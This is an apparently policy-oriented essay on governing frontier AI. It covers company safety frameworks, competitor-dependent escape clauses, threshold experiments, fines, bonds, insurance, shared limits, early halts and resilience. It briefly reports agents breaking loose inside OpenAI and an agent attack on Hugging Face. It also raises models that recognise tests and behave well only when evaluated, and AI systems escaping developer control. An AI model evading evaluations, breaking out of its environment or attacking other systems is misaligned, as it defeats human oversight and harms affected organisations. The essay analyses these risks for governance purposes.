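At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. All of these people work for the company or sit on its board. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, a company can reorganise the people who judge whether its thresholds have been reached whenever it likes.

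Anthropic's new policy has a similar weakness. Williams and Freund note that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires independent review of a risk report only if the company has redacted the report significantly and the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar. Anthropic says no well-established organisations yet exist to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by committing to use them.

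An outside judge can also notice when a company reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in August 2026 that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to its risk report. METR's reviewers later agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which will stop being reassuring as the models improve. METR could only publish its opinion, but a judge with more authority could declare that a threshold had been reached and require the developer to respond.

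When the evidence is ambiguous, a judge will usually order safeguards if asked whether the developer has shown the model to be safe, but not if asked whether anyone has shown it to be dangerous. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both acted because they couldn't rule out the danger. The rules should require this approach so that it doesn't depend on the discretion of a company's leaders.

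California may soon have more outside AI auditors. OpenAI supports two state bills that would help: SB 813, on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Unless the law said otherwise, developers would still choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors and charging developers a fee.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

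The first version of Anthropic's policy had an escape clause that applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause considerably. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

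Under the old clause, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others didn't match them. Under Version 3.0, it starts with weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

Either version of the clause looks reasonable for one company, but the effects differ if every company adopts it. With the old clause, all the companies start with strong safeguards and keep them until one weakens its own. With the new one, they all start with weaker safeguards, and the promise to match competitors helps only after one company has strengthened its safeguards first.

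These clauses also encourage each company to consider only the risk it adds. Suppose six developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that 10 of the 12 points would remain if it stopped, and if all six continue for that reason, the full 12 points remain.

A clause that takes effect for everyone at once would avoid the problem of going first. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, came into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. AI developers could sign a commitment to pause at a stated trigger. The commitment would bind nobody until companies with, say, 80 percent of frontier computing power had signed. Companies with the remaining 20 percent could still carry on past the trigger, and the signatories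 would need a way to check on one another.

OpenAI's pauses suggest that a developer can sometimes bear the burden of acting alone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer and still launched Astra by 11 September. A pause of several months would be harder to bear. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui thought agreement would be difficult.

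### How uncertainty about the danger point undermines cooperation

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this difficulty in experiments about climate change, beginning with *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool. The first ten chips cost the player €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. Players could first propose a target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

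In one version the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If all ten contribute 15, each pays €6. A player who then drops out saves €6 but loses €15 to the catastrophe and another €0.75 from the smaller pool, so nobody gains by dropping out. Groups usually reached the threshold. They also did well when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and cooperation collapsed. Within that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This saves the contributor €0.15 on average, and the usual return adds €0.05, so a chip that costs €1 is worth only €0.20 to the person who pays for it, though it is worth €2 to the group. The group would do best to contribute all 200 chips, but each member gains by letting the others pay.

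In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the uncertainty was below a dividing line, and almost never did when it was above. The payoffs above explain why such a line exists. If the range is W chips wide, an extra chip within it is worth 15/W + 0.05 euros to its contributor, which exceeds the €1 cost of an expensive chip only if W is less than about 16. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore not make an expensive chip worth buying.

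AI developers are in a similar position if none of them knows how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous. Better tests would help each company choose its own safeguards, but they might do little for cooperation until they are very precise. The comparison is limited because developers deal with each other repeatedly, differ greatly in size, and could gain far more by racing ahead than a student could by keeping a few euros.

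The experiments also suggest that governments could get around this problem by setting a definite line and penalizing developers that cross it, even though they can't make the danger point itself certain. Each developer would then know exactly where the line was and what it would lose by crossing it, even if the line was somewhat arbitrary. For this purpose, a measure that everyone can check may be better than one that tracks the danger more closely but is easier to dispute.

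### What the law adds

A penalty works if a company expects to lose more by breaking a commitment than it gains. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $100 million, and a regulator would detect and prove a breach 80 percent of the time. The penalty then has to be more than $125 million.

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent more than that, between $4 million and $15 million, on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The fine alone is unlikely to stop a large company from releasing a valuable model, although the company could also lose customers and investors if it were publicly found to have broken the law. The EU can fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is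 enough to affect its decision about releasing the model.

Laws that enforce a company's own promises also give it a reason to promise less. Both leading developers now keep separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy, and OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's framework applies to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. That scope does not clearly cover training runs, which were the main concern in both of OpenAI's pauses. Legislators could fix this by setting a few minimum triggers, including for training, and leaving companies free to promise more.

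In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

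This shows that a government can act within days when it wants to. But a company can't prepare safeguards for a trigger the government hasn't published, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are reacting to danger, politics or lobbying. If the government stated which test results would lead it to delay a release, it could act almost as quickly and much less arbitrarily.

### Bonds and insurance

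Developers could make their promises more believable without waiting for a law, for example by posting a bond, a sum of money held by a third party that the developer loses if it passes a trigger without the promised safeguards. In the example above, the bond would have to be more than $125 million. If tying up that money costs the developer 5 percent a year, that is a little over $6 million annually, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

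A bond can also allow for revision of the trigger. An independent panel could release the money if new evidence showed that the trigger was in the wrong place, but the developer could not release it alone. If a company believes that a few months' lead will decide who dominates the industry, however, it may be willing to forfeit even a very large bond.

Insurance would give an outside party a financial reason to monitor the developer. An insurer could require safeguards at stated capability levels and raise the premium or cancel cover if the developer didn't adopt them. This could work for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where losses are limited and insurers already have experience with hacking. It would work less well for catastrophes. Insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism after September 2001, and they have no record from which to price the loss of control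 of an AI system. Policies also cap payouts. Under a $1 billion cap, a $1 billion accident and a $1 trillion disaster cost the insurer the same, so it has little extra reason to prevent the larger one.

### Agreeing on responses and limits in advance

Mengesha (2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which organisations would record in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. This would fill a gap in company frameworks, which concentrate on what a model can do. Both of OpenAI's broader pauses in 2026 followed incidents instead. If OpenAI had registered a response to "an agent breaks into another company's systems", it would have had to decide beforehand who could stop training, whom to notify and what would allow work to resume.

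A registry could also show where plans conflict. Two companies might each expect the other to warn the government, or a regulator might be counting on a shutdown that no developer has prepared. Companies could easily update their entries, and dated copies of old entries would show whether a company had weakened its plans just before they were needed.

However, a company could file a vague entry in the registry, such as "we will take appropriate action". Entries would be more useful if each had to name a decision maker, a first step and a deadline, and if someone compared them with what the company did after every serious incident. Some details would have to stay confidential because an attacker could exploit them. Registration alone wouldn't persuade a company to make a large sacrifice. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players could announce what they intended to contribute, but cooperation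 still collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. A registry is therefore best suited to the practical side of a response, where companies mostly want the same thing but haven't planned for it.

OpenAI's proposal for shared limits addresses the harder problem of cost. The company began moving towards joint rules during the second pause. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives and help monitor them.

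In November, Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported a more specific version of the idea from Pachocki, who suggested using perplexity as the metric. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

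The proposal has two advantages. A numerical limit gives developers a definite stopping point, which the threshold experiments suggest is much easier to cooperate around than an unknown danger point. Because everyone would stop at the same point, no company would fall behind by keeping its word. The risk of falling behind was Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone.

Developers would also have to agree on which safeguards are good enough to go past the line, and that judgment is much harder to reduce to a number. If each company decides for itself, the one most eager to continue will declare its safeguards adequate first, and the others will feel pressure to follow. The limits are also meant to move as safeguards improve, and this again raises the question of who may revise a commitment, in this case for a whole industry.

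Shared limits would therefore need an outside body that measures the models, judges the safeguards and approves any change to the limits. Governments would probably have to give this body legal authority, both to bind developers that don't volunteer and to protect those that do from competition law. Until then, a few developers could test the idea by setting a first limit just above the level of their current models and letting an outside evaluator decide when each developer may pass it.

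## When to impose limits early instead of waiting for a trigger

A first limit set just above the level of today's models would still let developers continue until they reached it. Some people want governments to stop developers sooner because they doubt anyone will recognise a dangerous model in time. Flood planners seldom have this argument because the sea rises slowly and they can measure it. AI differs from the sea in four ways that affect how far a government can rely on triggers.

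### How AI differs from a rising sea

Unlike the sea in flood planning, developers and states react to policy. If a government announces that it will restrict training once a model scores 200 on some index, developers may rush to finish large training runs first, or game the index. Forecasts can also change behavior. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms whose house price predictions influence what people pay. An official forecast that a rival state is close to a breakthrough could likewise start a race.

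People try to get around AI rules, as they do tax and banking rules, but a government can usually respond by adjusting the settings of a trigger-based policy. It can keep its test questions secret, use outside evaluators and bring a rule into force on the day it announces it. Waiting for a trigger fails, however, if dangerous models recognise every test and behave as well as safe ones, because no trigger value can then separate them.

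AI also has no equivalent of a tide gauge. Kolt and colleagues explain that a model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but that particular abilities can appear suddenly. In 2020, GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples, which smaller models of similar design could not do. They compare this to water freezing, but the freezing point of water is known, whereas nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous. A trigger can still work for harms such as fraud, which are frequent enough to count. For rare and severe harms, the tests may be so weak that it is better to adopt the safeguard at once, as the earlier calculation showed.

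A country can survive a flood and prepare for the next one, as Britain did when it planned the Thames Barrier after the 1953 flood. Governments may not get the same chance to learn from halting AI too late. Barnett and Scher write that in that case, "humanity loses".

People can learn from smaller AI failures. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face that led the company to pause some training. But staff can learn only from the agents they catch, and they may not catch the most dangerous one. Barnett and Scher add that evidence that convinces some people often fails to convince others, so a near miss may not lead to action. A plan that adapts only after a harm occurs is useless against a harm that allows no second try, but one that adapts in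 response to near misses and experiments may still work.

AI can also advance faster than the institutions that govern it can respond. The European Union took over three years to pass its AI Act, which will be difficult to amend, according to CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*. Kolt and colleagues argue that when a harm spreads through connected systems, delay multiplies the harm, while the downsides of acting early usually only add up.

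When damage compounds, even a small chance of danger can justify early limits. Suppose a precaution sacrifices 1 unit of benefit a month and fully prevents a danger that may or may not exist. If the danger is real and nobody acts, the damage starts at 1 unit and doubles every month. Over three months, the precaution sacrifices 3 units and a real danger does 8 units of damage if ignored, so the precaution is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 37.5 percent. Over six months, the figures are 6 and 64, and the chance has to be above only about 9 percent. Real damage eventually stops doubling, and the benefits lost to a precaution can compound too, for example if it delays medical research. The case for early limits is strongest for failures that spread quickly.

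Officials can adjust to faster progress by setting triggers lower and drafting emergency powers in advance. These adjustments stop helping if the response takes longer than any warning officials could get.

Governments can use much of the planners' method without gauges or repeated floods. They can still test policies against many futures, set minimum standards and keep conditions separate from dates. Lempert recommends the approach for situations that are sure to surprise experts and decision makers, which describes AI well.

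Even a halt needs this kind of planning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on training and judges them technically sufficient if governments adopt them at once. But it warns that new capabilities or development methods could make the limits less effective. If the limits stopped being sufficient, a flood planner would say the halt had reached its adaptation tipping point, and would ask which policy should replace or supplement it.

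### Halting before the danger point is known

Barnett and Scher expect developers to build systems far more capable than people, possibly in the 2020s, without knowing how to inspect the systems' motives or shape their goals. They regard loss of control as the default outcome and think the research needed to prevent it may take decades. If they are right, waiting for a trigger would help little, because there would be no adequate safeguard to adopt when a model reached it. The only response would be to stop, and governments would need to have prepared for that long before.

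Others who favour early action describe the danger in similar terms. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026) that he believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at 5 percent might still agree with them, because even that could seem too high for a loss nobody can reverse.

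The draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of training, tracks AI chips and bans research that advances towards superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that the agreement bans this research because better algorithms also drive AI progress, and controls on chips don't stop people from inventing them. Companies could keep offering their existing models, but the public would lose future improvements, which supporters consider a modest sacrifice.

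Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before. Barnett and Scher cite the treaty that bans biological weapons and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They concede the comparison is imperfect, because advanced AI would be far more useful to economies and armies, and the chips used to train a dangerous model also have many harmless uses.

Critics object that an early limit may be hard to lift if it turns out to be a mistake. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter" from which the industry would struggle to recover. This seems unlikely for a pause of a few months, since the chips and published research would remain and existing models would still earn money. It is more plausible for a halt of decades, during which specialists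 would retire and factories would close. Barnett and Scher also accept that whoever controls the means to stop AI could abuse them. They propose that many countries share control under the same rules, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Another objection is that the least careful developers would take over if the most careful ones stopped. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause. If there isn't one, he wants safety-minded companies to stay ahead, then pause for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would spend that time on safety research using very advanced models, and release a superintelligence they hope is safe just before less careful rivals could build one. A company that had already stopped, regardless of what its rivals did, would have no lead left to use this way.

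Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company can stop for a limited time, move its researchers to safety and product work, and resume training if others don't follow. Alexander's objection is much weaker against this kind of pause, because the company could give up only part of its lead. Irving admits that a conditional pause requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. A fixed-length pause would require less judgment.

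The size of the lead also matters for governments. Barnett and Scher think the United States could pause on its own first if its lead over China were large enough, and negotiate a wider pause in the meantime. If the lead were small, they think China would have to take part from the beginning.

### Adapting through if-then commitments

Supporters of if-then commitments agree that governments can't wait for proof, but Xavier argues that speculative claims alone don't justify "broad, undifferentiated restrictions." He wants governments to act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know and revise their controls as they learn. Well-documented harms, such as scams, need safeguards now. A halt on new models would do little about scams, because existing models would remain in use. Dangers that are still emerging are better suited to monitoring and preset thresholds.

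This approach also sacrifices less if the danger is further away than advocates of a halt believe, because people would get years of better medicines and software that a halt would deny them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's threshold commitments led to some real safeguards in 2025 and 2026, while the major powers have not agreed to halt anything.

The main complaint about adaptive plans is that they give people an excuse for delay. Officials can always say they are still monitoring, and developers can always ask for one more test. Kolt and colleagues observe that regulators often avoid deciding what level of risk should make them act, postponing the decision until they have more evidence.

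A government can make delay harder by setting a deadline. For example, a rule could start protections on 1 March unless the developer has shown by then that its model is below the threshold. The protections would then start even if testing was unfinished. Regulators could also act on interim results, as Kolt and colleagues recommend, if early attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour succeed. Critics of precautionary rules say that such rules give up too many of the benefits of new technology. That loss is easier to accept if the protections end promptly once the developer shows that its model is below the threshold.

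Adaptive plans can cause delay, but so can a proposal for a permanent ban, which can spend years in negotiation and protect nobody in the meantime. An if-then rule with a deadline may take effect sooner because more people can support it. However, this argument for if-then rules works only if a useful safeguard exists. If Barnett and Scher are right that no safeguard would be adequate for superintelligence, the "then" part of the rule has to be an order to stop.

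### Putting resilience first

A resilience strategy assumes that some AI systems will cause harm whatever governments do, and tries to limit the damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They therefore favour many kinds of defence besides making the models themselves safe. They call resilience the most neglected approach and say it "must become central".

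They also think people and organisations change too slowly for AI to transform society overnight, which would leave time to build defences. Two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that high-stakes fields adopt AI decades after its invention, largely for safety reasons. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) report in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can safeguard against the risks. Hackers can also use a model before hospitals or power companies approve it.

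In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) builds on Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex technologies. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and events move too fast for people to intervene. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common and looks for firebreaks that would stop them from spreading.

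Many of his firebreaks are simple. A company can cap the number of orders its purchasing agent may place in an hour, so that an error produces ten unwanted orders instead of thousands. A power company can stay able to run its network without AI. Data centre operators can learn to shut down one customer's system without cutting off everyone else. Most of these measures work even if nobody knows who or what caused the accident, which is a considerable advantage because the players in RAND's crisis exercises responded quite differently depending on whom they blamed.

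Jackson also thinks resilience can give a country a competitive advantage. Suppose AI brings the leading country benefits of 100 a year but accidents cost it 95, for a net gain of 5. A rival adopts the same AI five years later, with accident costs 5 percent lower. It gains 9.75 a year and overtakes the leader in total gains just over ten years after the leader started. The result depends heavily on accident costs. If the leader's were only 20 a year, the rival would need about 400 years to catch up. Jackson likewise expects resilience to matter most in futures where AI causes a lot of damage.

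Resilience also has a cooperation problem, because a company may not bother with firebreaks if it expects failures at careless suppliers or customers to reach it anyway. After the September 2001 attacks, researchers worried that companies would neglect protection against terrorism for the same reason.

The most serious objection is that some losses destroy a society's ability to recover. Manual controls at a power station would help little if people had permanently lost control of far more capable AI systems. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defences will keep up in biology, where they think weapons are much easier to develop than protection against them.

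Jackson doesn't dispute this. He sets extinction aside to focus on smaller disasters, and says he isn't arguing against prevention. But he thinks some of the same measures would be valuable in extreme cases. For example, a country with good public health defences is more likely to get through the first months of an engineered pandemic, before vaccines are available. Kapoor and colleagues present resilience as one part of a portfolio, so the objection applies mainly to anyone who would rely on resilience alone. Even Barnett and Scher want research on defences against an AI system that has escaped its developers.

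### Four questions for choosing

These strategies partly address different dangers, so a government doesn't have to pick one for everything. For each harm, it can ask whether people could recover. If they could, adapting is usually better, because a later government can correct the mistake if a trigger comes too late.

If people couldn't recover from a harm, waiting for a trigger is good enough only if a signpost can reliably detect the danger before the harm occurs and the lead time is shorter than the warning time. The warning time is the period between a reliable reading and the harm. If either condition fails, the government should impose limits before there is any reading.

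The government then has to ask whether it can undo the early measure. If it can, it should impose the measure and set a date to review it. If it can't, acting and waiting could both cause permanent harm, so it should look for a shorter or narrower measure that it can reverse. Resilience is useful throughout because it can change the answers. A tested manual backup makes some failures recoverable, and training an emergency team in advance shortens the lead time.

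The table applies the questions to two cases. In one, a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that may be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and no comparable model is public. In the other, a government agency wants to use AI to decide welfare claims.

| Question | Publishing the weights | Deciding benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| Can people recover from the harm? | No | Mostly, if the agency finds and corrects its errors |
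| Can a signpost detect it in time? | Not reliably | Yes, if staff recheck a sample of claims |
| Is the lead time shorter than the warning time? | No; defences take years and there may be no warning | Yes, if staff can still decide claims themselves |
| Can the government undo an early limit? | Yes; the developer can publish later | Yes, but people would wait longer for decisions in the meantime |
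| Better approach | Limit early, with regular reviews | Adapt |

Tests before release can't show that publishing a model's weights is safe, because users can later retrain the model or give it new tools. Barnett and Scher argue that publishing advanced models also lets more groups continue AI development, which makes any later halt harder to enforce. They suggest asking whether the world could still stop dangerous AI development if a particular model were public. If it couldn't, publishing that model would take that option away from every later government.

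The early limit will probably not last long, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The government should therefore review it every few months and strengthen defences while it lasts. CFG favours defences that keep up with new threats over just controlling access. It also notes that open-weight models support innovation outside the largest companies, which is a good reason not to limit ordinary models.

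The benefits agency can learn from its mistakes. Suppose it decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 3 percent wrong. Staff recheck 400 claims chosen at random, and the agency suspends the system if they find 20 or more errors. With an error rate of 3 percent, the chance of a false alarm in any month is about 2 percent. If the rate jumps to 8 percent, the chance of missing it that month is less than 1 percent. About 500 extra people would get a wrong decision before the agency noticed, but it could reopen the month's claims and pay those people what it owed.

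Xavier proposes rules of this kind for public bodies, though he hasn't tested them. His rules would classify each use of AI partly by how easily people can reverse an error, and would automatically tighten controls or suspend the use when preset warning signs appear. Each body would also review its incidents and near misses every three or six months.

Some decisions in public services need early limits as well. If an AI system wrongly recommends deporting someone or taking a child into care, later compensation may not repair the harm, so a person should make those decisions from the start. An agency that uses AI to decide claims should also keep some staff who know how to decide them. Without them, suspending the system will leave the agency unable to pay anyone, so managers will hesitate to suspend it when the error rate reaches the trigger.
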